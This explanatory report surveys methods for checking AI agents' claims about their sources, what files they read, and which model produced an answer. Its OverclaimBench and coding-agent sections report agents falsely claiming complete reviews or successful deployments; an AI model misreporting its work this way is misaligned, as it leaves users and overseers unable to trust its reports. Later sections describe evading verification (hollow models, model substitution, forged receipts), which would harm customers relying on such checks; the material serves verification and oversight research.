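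In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in long documents such as company reports, where a sentence often repeats a figure from a chart. They covered the passage a benchmark lists as an answer's source, while leaving a copy of the fact elsewhere in the input. Across four models, 41 to 56% of correct answers stayed correct after this, but not after the researchers covered every copy they had marked. ContextCite split the credit among the copies, giving the listed passage about a third of the score it gave passages without copies.

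The remedy is to find all the copies and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues used software to find copies, and covering those closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering every marked copy. But removing the copies together shows only that the answer depends on the fact, not which copy the model used. At best, A could certify that its diagnosis depends on an error code that files 7 and 12 both contain.

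### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

M's memory can act as one more copy, and a tester can't delete it. If M knows the code's meaning from training, removing the manual makes little difference, even if M took the explanation from the manual. A low score therefore shows that M didn't need the manual, but not that M ignored it.

A tester can get around this by changing the fact in the document and checking whether the answer follows the document or the model's memory. The earlier experiment with Paris as the capital of Italy changed a fact in this way. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a date or other number throughout the documents with a false one.

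In six models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, 1.2 to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of these, about as often as to answers from the documents. However, models usually followed the text even when they could answer from memory. One Qwen model could give the answer without any documents in 220 cases, but followed the altered documents in 191 of them.

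These rates depend on how believable the change is. For the same Qwen model, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of the largest model's records, the output flagged the false value and gave the true one, so the test may become harder to run on more capable models.

Abbas and colleagues then looked for a way to detect answers from memory without changing the documents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ContextCite scored 0.507 on the only model they tested it on. The best signals compared the model's output probabilities at the disputed value with and without the documents, and averaged 0.79. But over half of the citations their detector flagged were sound, and it mostly measured what information a model had stored rather than what it had used to answer.

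Software that checks whether a passage supports a statement also did no better than chance. It should have done better here, because the altered documents no longer contained the original value. But with unaltered documents, even a perfect support check could not show whether the model used the document, since a correct citation passes either way.

B can use this approach without access to M, because B controls the folder. B could copy the folder, replace the code in log file 7 with one that the manual defines as an expired certificate, and ask A for a new diagnosis. If A now identifies the certificate as the cause, its answer depends on that code. If A still identifies the clock, it may be relying on other evidence, or it may have detected that the new code doesn't fit the rest of the files.

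### Estimating the effect of a training text

To test learning origin in the same way, someone would have to retrain M without the text, which is too expensive for a large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates the effect without retraining. In a common form, the formula is:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ × (H + λI)⁻¹ × g(text)

The gradient g(answer) lists how quickly the model's prediction error on the answer changes as each weight changes, and g(text) does the same for the training text. The matrix H measures the curvature of the training error, which is how sharply the error over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The small number λ keeps the calculation stable. A positive result means giving the text slightly more importance in training would make the answer more likely.

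For example, suppose a model has only two weights, the answer's gradient is (2, 1), and the curvature is 6 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. If we ignore λ, a text with gradient (3, 0) has an influence of 2 × 3 / 6 = 1, and a text with gradient (0, 1) has an influence of 1 × 1 / 0.5 = 2. The second text matters more despite its smaller gradient, because the rest of the training data barely constrain the weight it affects.

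For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 quintillion entries. The usual approximation, EK-FAC, estimates each layer's curvature separately from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 281 trillion entries with about 34 million. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature along each direction using measured values, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains.

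The tester still has to calculate a gradient for every candidate text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this intractable for the whole training set and uses a sample of 5 million documents. Such a sample can miss the text from which the model learned a fact.

The estimates can also be unreliable. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compared EK-FAC with another method on a model with 2.8 billion weights, and both did poorly, although the test included only 400 training texts. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. The formula also describes a tiny change in a text's importance, so it doesn't show that M would lack the fact if the text had been absent.

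### Finding the same words in the training data

Searching for matching text is much faster. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data of OLMo, a fully open family of models. It uses a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Doubling the data adds only one step to a search, so searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 steps. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

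When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in web pages from OLMo's training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model might have learned the fact from other pages that worded it differently, and a page can contain the phrase while denying the claim.

The absence of a match is weak evidence too, because a model can paraphrase what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method at ranking the true source first.

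### Training a model to name its sources

A model could also name its training sources from memory, but ordinary models are very bad at this. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which 86 to 91% of the references that models gave from memory were invented. Of the real ones, 24 to 46% were misattributed.

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) proposed teaching a model to connect facts with the documents it learns them from. Huang and colleagues extended this from invented biographies to Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers. The simple version adds each document's title to the end of its text during further training. Their improved version also trains the model on questions about the facts in a named document, and on answers that cite their source documents. The software restricts citations to titles on a fixed list,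 so the model can't invent a title, but it can still choose the wrong one.

For Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights, the improved version raised the share of correct citations on every task, by up to 30.2 percentage points over the simple version. GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers than these models but cited less reliably.

In these tests, a citation counts as correct if the named document supports the answer or matches the expected document. A correct citation does not show that the model learned the fact from that document, since the fact may have appeared in many places and the model may have learned only which title goes with it. The evidence is stronger when a fact appears in only one place. Huang and colleagues' tests include fictional documents written after the models' original training, so a model that answers correctly about them almost certainly learned the facts from those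 documents or from training examples made from them. Similarly, if the vendor's manual contains a misprint found nowhere else, and M repeats it without the manual in its context, M probably learned it from the manual or a copy.

### Who can check which claim

Each method requires access that B may not have.

| Method | What it can show | What the tester needs | Who has it in the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
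| Reading the cited passage | Support | The document | B |
| Deleting sources | Cause, if there are no copies | The exact context and M's output probabilities | A's operator or an auditor, if M's host provides the probabilities |
| Changing a fact | Cause, in the test run | Control of the documents and a fresh run | B, if A agrees to the run |
| Influence functions | An estimate of learning origin | The weights and training data | M's developer, or anyone if both are public |
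| Matching text | That the words were available in training | The training data | M's developer, or anyone if the data are public |

Support is the only one of the three claims that A can routinely certify to B today. B can check it by opening the manual, finding the code and reading the definition, without trusting A or its operator. When A cites the manual, B should therefore treat the citation as a claim that the manual supports the answer, whatever A says about where the answer came from.

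A can certify, to a limited extent, which sources caused its answer. If its operator runs ContextCite, B has to trust the operator's account of the test, unless an auditor runs it independently. B doesn't have to trust the operator to report the result honestly if B runs its own test with altered files. But that test shows only how the altered fact affects a new run, and A could have reached the diagnosis it is selling in some other way.

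Nobody has a general certificate of learning origin, even for the developer's own use. An outsider can at least investigate a fully open model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) uses one for its case study partly because the weights and training data are public. For a closed model, B has to rely on the developer or on proofs about the training set, which could show at most that the manual was in it.

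So A should say "Log file 7 contains this code, and the vendor's manual defines it as a rejected time stamp," which B can check, rather than "I got it from log file 7 and the manual." If B has run the test with the altered code and the diagnosis changed, A can add that.

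## Showing what an agent read and did

Whether log file 7 influenced A's diagnosis depends on what happened inside model M. Claim 4, "I read all 40 files", is easier to check if "read" means that each file's text entered M's context. That text normally enters through tool calls, so anyone with the harness's full transcript can search it for lines from each file, without a theory of what M believes or intends.

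The same tool results are often still in M's context when M writes its report, so A could check the claim too, but agents often get such claims wrong.

### How often agents claim too much

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test in which an agent is asked to review a folder of files and report how it did the review. The five tasks are auditing a billing service's security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether payment software is ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from its backlog. The folders held 100 to 519 files and fit into the context of all eight commercial models tested.

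Software then searched the transcripts for the files each agent had touched. A file counted as touched if a tool's output included at least one line found in no other file, so listing a file's name was not enough. If an agent passed work to subagents, their reading counted too. When an agent had left files untouched, a judge model classified what its report claimed about coverage. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

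| Outcome | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the report was misleading, either because it falsely claimed a complete review (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%). In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

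These counts limit how much B should believe claim 4. The agent touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if it had also claimed a complete review in all 366, only 47% of those claims would have been true.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, probably mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

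The test counts a file as touched if the agent read even one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, so the test probably understates how often agents falsely claim to have read everything. On the other hand, Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and an agent with only 40 files might do better. The test also doesn't distinguish an agent that lied from one that lost track, but B would be misled either way.

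Reading more did not make the agents more candid about what they had missed. In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring the use of subagents cut the share of incomplete runs from 57% to 33%, but the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Across all runs, the share with misleading reports still fell, from 46% to about 30%.

### Real work, wrongly described

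OverclaimBench uses invented tasks, but similar errors are common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

An agent that wrongly reports success has often done real work. In one case, an agent sent off a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The system was healthy, but it was still running the old version. In another, an agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". A useful record therefore has to show both that an action took place and which file or version it involved.

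Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the transcript. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones. If B thought a claim had a 50% chance of being faithful and FaithDetector didn't flag it, that chance would rise to 88%.

Users have trouble catching these errors themselves. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, who considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. But FaithDetector needs the transcript, which A's operator could edit before handing it over.

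### Receipts for tool calls

A receipt is a signed record, made by something other than the model, that a particular tool call took place. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that works as follows:

1. The model asks to use a tool, for example to search log file 7 for an error code. The runtime, which is the part of the harness that carries out such requests, runs the search.
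2. The runtime writes a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts from the output, and short fingerprints of the request and the output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
3. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes an answer and labels each claim with its type and the receipt it rests on.
4. Checking software looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and applies a test that suits the type of claim.

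The types come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge. A direct report of a tool's output must match the receipt. The premises of an inference must appear in the receipt, though the software doesn't check the reasoning. A claim that cites a website requires a record that the agent fetched the page, and "I found nothing" requires a receipt with zero results. The software flags claims that have no evidence.

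Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. The system caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. It added about 12 milliseconds to each response. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls but only 82.3% of inferences presented as facts, partly because that check relies on the model to label its own inferences.

Live use may be harder. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) tested a related system on 60 answers from agents using real tools, some of which had been made to fail. The system caught 25 of the 26 answers containing a claim that the receipts did not support, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. At those rates, a pass would raise B's confidence in an answer from 50% to 94%, while a failure would lower it only to 28%. The sample is small, but a tool that flags 38% of sound answers would be hard to use as a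 strict gate.

### Who holds the signing key

Basu's receipts can protect A's operator from its own model's mistakes, but they do little for B, because signing a receipt and checking it require the same secret key. Even if B has the key, B can confirm only that someone who holds it signed the receipt. A's operator also holds the key and could have signed a receipt for a search that never happened.

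Maxwell uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the secret key can make. The key sits in a separate program between the agent and its tools, so an agent that an attacker has hijacked cannot forge receipts. This works only if the agent has no other route to its tools. A's operator still runs the program, so B is relying on the operator's own claim, though the signature makes it harder for the operator to change that claim later.

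In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving the call should sign the receipt instead. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond. No service had adopted the scheme when Figuera described it, and a service could collude with the operator.

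The records may also be incomplete. An agent that avoids the participating services leaves no receipts, and a log could return only some of the receipts it holds. For claim 4, a missing receipt only hurts A, because A needs to show one for every file. Claim 5, that A has not seen B's highest price, is harder to support because it requires a complete record.

For the log files, B can rely on its own file server, which it already trusts. For the vendor's manual, A could use a web proof, in which an outside notary helps prove what a website sent during an encrypted session. According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), the notary doesn't learn the contents, and the agent can choose which parts to reveal. B then has to trust the notary and the website, but not A's operator. In both cases, the evidence shows only that the text reached A's harness, not that it reached M.

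### A file opened after the question

If A opens file 31 only when B asks about it, A can answer correctly even though its earlier claim to have read all 40 files was false.

B can't rely on the times on the receipts to expose this, because a dishonest signer can backdate them. Figuera therefore uses the time the public log recorded a receipt when deciding whether to accept one signed with a stolen key. Maxwell's log can establish the order of events without a clock, because each entry contains a fingerprint that depends on all the earlier entries. If A sends B the latest fingerprint along with its claim, nobody can later insert an earlier reading of file 31 without changing that fingerprint.

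### A true "I found nothing"

A receipt with zero results proves that a search came back empty, but the search may have missed relevant entries. For example, if A searched the log files for "clock error", it would find nothing, because the vendor's software writes a numeric code instead.

A failed search can also look like one that found nothing. Maxwell's receipts record whether a call succeeded, returned an error, was rejected by the tool before running, or crashed halfway. Only a successful call can support the claim "I found nothing". *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes another error, the context miss, in which the agent reports that information is missing when it is already in its context. Searching the transcript would reveal this error.

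A should report the search terms, the files it searched and whether the search finished. B has the files, so it can repeat the search in seconds and then decide whether the terms were sensible.

### A claim that comes from memory

Suppose an earlier call to M worked from a summary and stored the note "Read all 40 files". The next day, a new call retrieves the note and repeats it to B. A log would correctly show that M read the note, but the note may be based only on the summary.

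*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes typed provenance for an agent's memory. Each entry has a role, such as an observed event, somebody's report or a hypothesis, and links to the entries it came from. An unverified entry can never become an observed event, however often the agent summarizes it. Two notes that go back to one source count as one source. Before the agent makes a claim about its own history, software follows the links and classifies the claim as supported, unknown or unavailable. "Unknown" means only that the agent lacks adequate evidence, so the claim may still be true.

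In 24 test cases written by hand, the system let none of the 19 unsafe claims through without a qualification and kept all five supported ones. A simpler rule that only tagged entries with their source let 18 of the 19 through. The cases were already in a structured form, so they tested the rules but not the harder job of extracting claims from a model's prose.

The system's policy can also protect confidential information by requiring the agent to give the same reply whether it has no record or has one it may not reveal. B would then learn nothing from the reply "I have no record of your price."

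### What a complete log leaves open

Suppose B has a complete log, which it trusts, of everything that entered M's context and every tool call A made. The log shows that the text of the files reached M, and it shows which commands A ran and what results it got. It does not show that M paid attention to the text, understood it or drew the right conclusion.

In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report 16.8% of the defects even when all the evidence had entered their context. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single flawed proof to check. In some runs, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, then certified the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and filled in what it expected to see. A log would show only that the model had received the whole file.

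An agent may also read a record that makes no difference to what it does. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) hid a record that agents needed before they could properly take an action. Hiding it made the agents much less likely to act, but they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of the completed runs. So when a log shows that an agent read such a record and then acted, the agent might have done the same without the record.

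An agent can also read a file without acting on it. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), nine models worked in simulated public services with open-ended instructions. They opened a relevant file in 97% of runs and named something they could change in 72%, but worked on it in 4.3%. In about a third of the runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, so the low rate isn't clear evidence of inattention.

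*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes agent execution records, which are meant to capture an agent's reasons as well as its actions. At each step, the agent writes down what it intended, observed and concluded. Separate software records its tool calls, commands and file changes, then compares the two accounts. The comparison would catch an agent that reports searching one region's data when it searched another's.

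But the comparison can't confirm the agent's reasons. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs in which an agent checks the same database service with identical commands, once because it is working through a list of possible causes and once because it has noticed a clue in an error message. The command logs are the same, so only the agent's own account distinguishes the two runs.

B can get some evidence of understanding by planting a harmless inconsistency that shows up only when someone compares two of the log files. Smyth and colleagues used defects of this kind and checked that a model did not report them when any necessary file was missing. If A points out the inconsistency, it has almost certainly used both files, though B learns nothing about the other 38.

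## Showing which model produced the answer

A's last claim, "I am model M", matters because A's record of past diagnoses is evidence only about the model that made them. Suppose M gets 87% of diagnoses right and a cheaper model gets 65%, roughly the range that Bi and colleagues found. If A's operator shows B M's record but answers with the cheaper model, B will be 87% confident in a diagnosis that is only 65% likely to be right.

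*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several tricks operators can use to save money, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, dropping the early part of a long conversation, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, also makes a model cheaper to run but can make it worse.

Customers can also get a worse model by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a comparison of companies serving the model Kimi K2, in which some matched a reference version's tool use only 61 to 72% of the time. It also mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

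### Why asking the model doesn't help

A model cannot inspect its own weights, so if B asks for its name, the answer comes from its instructions or its training. A's operator can put "You are model M" at the top of any model's context. Even a sincere answer can mislead B. If the operator stores each of M's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, the compressed model will still call itself M, but M's test record may no longer apply.

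B can't reliably recognize M from its output alone, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). B could also collect many replies and compare them statistically with replies from a trusted copy of M. According to Song, such tests fail when the operator substitutes another model in 20% of replies or fewer. In the example above, substitution in 20% of replies would lower average accuracy from 87% to about 83%, and B wouldn't know which replies came from the cheaper model.

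B therefore needs evidence linking this answer to specific weights. That evidence could come from a chip, a second run of the model, spot-checks of the calculation, or a cryptographic proof.

### A signature from the chip

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change. The chip computes a checksum of the program and signs it with a secret key that the chip maker built in. This signed statement is called an attestation. If the program also computes a checksum of the weights it loads and signs each reply, B can check that the reply came from a known program running known weights.

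Attestation covers every reply with the least overhead of any method. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which protected mode reduced output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

B does not need the weights, but has to trust the chip maker's keys and the chip's resistance to tampering. B also has to know that the program does what its publisher claims, since an attested program could forward requests to another machine. The hardware is harder to trust when the party under suspicion owns it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and finds none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

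### Running the model again

Someone who has M's weights can give M the same request and see whether it produces the same reply. But two honest runs can differ because computers round the results of decimal arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip and on how many requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable token, and produced 80 different replies.

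The Token-DiFR method allows for such small differences. To pick a model's next token, the software can add random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that fixes every later random number. If the checker knows the seed, it can work out which token M should have picked.

Suppose M scores "clock" at 3.0 and "disk" at 2.6, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 3.1 and 3.2, so the reply should contain "disk". If it contains "clock" instead, the gap is only 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it contains "cable", whose total is −1, the gap is 4.2, and a different model is a more likely explanation. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens.

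In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method rated a 4-bit copy as more suspicious than the real model over 99.9% of the time when given 300 tokens from each. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different types of chip.

If M's weights are public, B or anyone B trusts can do this today. If the weights are secret, only the developer or an auditor with access can. The checker also has to see the whole request.

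A related method compares compressed records of the model's activations and needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. However, a provider could generate the reply with another model, then run it through M and record M's activations. The record can therefore show that M processed the text, but not that M generated it.

### Spot-checking the calculation

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a small random part of the calculation. A neural network is made of units called neurons, and each one's activation depends on the activations of neurons in the layer before it. The check works as follows:

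1. The server runs the model and commits to all the activations.
2. The client picks a random neuron in the last layer. The server reveals its activation and those of the neurons that feed into it.
3. The client recalculates the activation using M's weights. If the inputs are 3 and 4 and the weights are 2 and −1, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so a server that had committed to a sum of 5 would fail.
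4. The client picks one of the neurons that fed into the first and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the request.

The check follows a path because cheating usually shows up only in the later layers, so a single neuron picked at random would often look correct. The path also ends at the client's request, which the server cannot change.

This cuts proof time from minutes to milliseconds. In Anchuri and colleagues' experiments, the check always caught a model that behaved very differently from M. Several attempts to forge the activations also failed, but nobody has proved that a cleverer forgery would fail. A model that behaves much like M may also pass the check.

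B needs a trustworthy commitment to M's weights but not the weights themselves. However, the check reveals some weights and activations, which a developer who keeps the model secret may not accept.

### Proving the whole calculation

A zero-knowledge proof can cover the whole calculation and keep the weights secret. B then relies on cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can find two sets of data with the same checksum, and on the checking software. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual procedure:

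1. **Commit.** The provider, which holds the weights and runs the model, publishes the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers) and a commitment to its weights.
2. **Run.** The provider runs the model on B's request and gets a reply.
3. **Prove.** The provider generates a proof that some set of weights matches the commitment and makes this architecture turn this request into this reply.
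4. **Verify.** B's software checks the proof against the architecture, the commitment, the request and the reply.

Step 4 doesn't repeat the calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a quick way to check such a product. Suppose the provider claims that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50),

where semicolons separate the rows. B picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87. Multiplying the first matrix by those results gives 65 + 174 = 239 and 195 + 348 = 543. The claimed product should give the same two numbers, and it does: 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543. If the provider had written 23 instead of 22, the first number would have been 249.

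For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes 125 billion multiplications and this check takes 75 million. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check, so that B doesn't need to see the matrices. They usually take the random numbers from a checksum of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't choose errors that would pass with those numbers.

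These proofs work with whole numbers, while models normally use rounded decimals. The provider therefore has to convert the model into a whole-number version, which can behave differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converted a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, and the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The provider has to serve the whole-number version, because otherwise even an honest reply may have no valid proof. B should also check that M's test record comes from that version.

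### How the cost has fallen

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply at that rate, with a separate pass for each token, would take about 18 days. Once the reply exists, however, one pass can cover all of it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured zkLLM again on a model with 7 billion weights, and it proved a pass over 1,024 tokens in 33.6 seconds.

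In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one H100 chip can generate proofs for about 110 tokens per second. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

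| System | Weights in the model | What the run covered | Proving time | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One pass | 803 s | Not given |
| zkLLM (measured again in 2026) | 7 billion | 1,024 tokens | 33.6 s | 341 times |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, averaged over a batch | 70–95 times |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 41–50 times |
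| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | One reply | 450 s, or 570 s with preparation | 103 times, with preparation |

The last column gives only a rough comparison, because each team measured the ordinary running time differently. The systems also prove different things. Solberg points out that FlashProve by default checks only the one token that follows a stretch of text, though an optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Sable checks every token, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

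*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with checksums, so that several machines can work at once. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a whole run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

### How much cheating a proof allows

FlashProve-Next, Song's system and not an Anthropic product, does not use the whole-number version. The provider runs its model as usual and records the intermediate results. It then commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are correct to within normal rounding.

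The guarantee covers only large amounts of cheating. By default, it allows just under half of the computation, or of the tokens in the reply, to be bad. A provider that sends the whole request to a cheaper model would exceed that limit, but one that replaces 49% of the tokens would not.

The number of samples sets the limit. If half of the computation is bad, 51 random samples will all miss it about once in 2⁵¹ attempts. Even a provider that could try a billion times would have only about a one in two million chance of succeeding. The 450-second run used 51 samples each for processing the request, computing the reply, and choosing its tokens.

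A stricter limit needs more samples. In the version with the strongest guarantee, lowering the limit from one half to one tenth raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song has used that version to prove full replies only on the 0.6-billion-weight model. A run on a 4-billion-weight model used just a few samples, and a test on a 30-billion-weight model covered only one component.

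A provider can also save money by committing to every reply and proving only a random 1% of them. If each proof costs about 100 times as much as running the model, this would roughly double the provider's computing bill. But a provider that cheated only in this sale would have a 99% chance of not being caught, so B should ask for a proof of this reply if the sale is important enough.

### A valid proof from a hollow model

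A valid proof shows that the reply is consistent with the committed weights, but not that those weights form a good model or even a large one. Gong and colleagues demonstrate this with what they call a hollow model, a small model expanded to fit the architecture of a large one.

A layer in a language model usually calculates changes and adds them to its input. If its weights make those changes zero, the output is the same as the input. A provider could declare a 100-layer model, fill 70 of the layers with such weights, and commit to the result. It could then answer requests with the other 30 layers, at much lower cost, and still prove that the replies match the declared model. The proof would be valid because the full model gives the same replies.

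The attack works only if the weights are secret, since anyone who could inspect them would see that most of the layers did nothing. Nobody can tell a hollow model from a real one by looking at the proofs, but Gong and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests may catch a provider that exaggerates too much.

### Tying the commitment to a test

The remedy is to test the committed model and publish the score with the commitment. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

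1. The developer publishes a commitment to M.
2. The evaluator sends M private test questions and accepts only answers with a valid proof for that commitment.
3. The evaluator publishes the score together with the commitment.
4. B gets the commitment from the evaluator and checks the proof of A's diagnosis against it.

If M is hollow, its score will show what the small model inside it can do. B wants to know this because it is paying for correct diagnoses, not extra layers. B should not take the commitment from A's operator, which could commit to a cheaper model and call it M.

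The proofs in step 2 stop a provider from using one model for the test and another for customers. Anchuri and colleagues mention a version of this trick, fairwashing, in which a company replaces a biased model with an unbiased one during an audit. At Sable's rates, proving 400 test answers of 4,096 tokens each would take about ten hours on one GPU and cost about $26. The evaluator could add a proof of calibration for the same commitment.

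The commitment should also cover the settings, because changing the reasoning effort alone can change a model's score. FlashProve-Next includes the provider's hidden instructions and its rule for choosing tokens. If A's operator adds its own instructions or tools, the evaluator has to test the whole agent.

### What the proof leaves out

B also needs to know what M was asked. A's operator could have a cheap model write the diagnosis, then send it to M with the instruction "Repeat this word for word." The proof would be valid because M would have produced the reply. B can rule this out by reading the whole request, but A may want to keep its prompt secret. In that case, an auditor could approve the prompt in advance, and the proof could show that the provider used the approved prompt.

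Even with an honest request and perfect proof that M wrote the diagnosis, the diagnosis can be wrong, so B still has to test it on a copy of the server. A proof that Lean accepts would be enough to establish a mathematical result, whichever model wrote it.

The proof also doesn't show that tool results are true, which Song lists among the things FlashProve-Next does not protect. A proof that M read a line about a slow clock and blamed the clock would still be valid if A's operator had made up the line, so B also needs a receipt from the machine that measured the clock.

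## Delegating work to another AI agent

Suppose B now wants someone to repair the payment server, and A offers to do it. B has to decide whether to give A the job and whether to check the result.

Say a successful repair is worth 10 to the shop and a failed one costs it 30, because a bad change could take the whole shop offline. If A succeeds with probability p, delegating without a check is worth

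10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30,

which is positive only if p is above 75%. At 70%, B would lose 2 on average. Now suppose B can pay 1 for a perfect check before the repair goes live, and can discard a bad repair at no further cost. B gains 10 in 70% of cases and nothing in the rest, so after paying for the check it expects to gain 6. Even a check that wrongly rejects 10% of good repairs and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones would leave it with 4.4. The perfect check is B's best option whenever p is between 10% and about 97%. Below that range B shouldn't delegate at all, and above it the check costs more than the failures it prevents.

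A's claim to be 90% sure that the repair will work does not by itself give B a reason to change its estimate. To move from 70% to 75%, B needs evidence, such as a calibration record, that agents are at least 1.3 times as likely to make this claim when their repairs succeed as when they fail.

Correcting an agent's stated confidence may not help much either. In *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026) adjusted agents' confidence based on their past performance, as judged by a small language model, and used the result to block harmful actions. This alone reduced harmful actions only marginally. When they added checks on the action itself, such as whether medical advice cited a trusted source, harmful actions fell by 87%.

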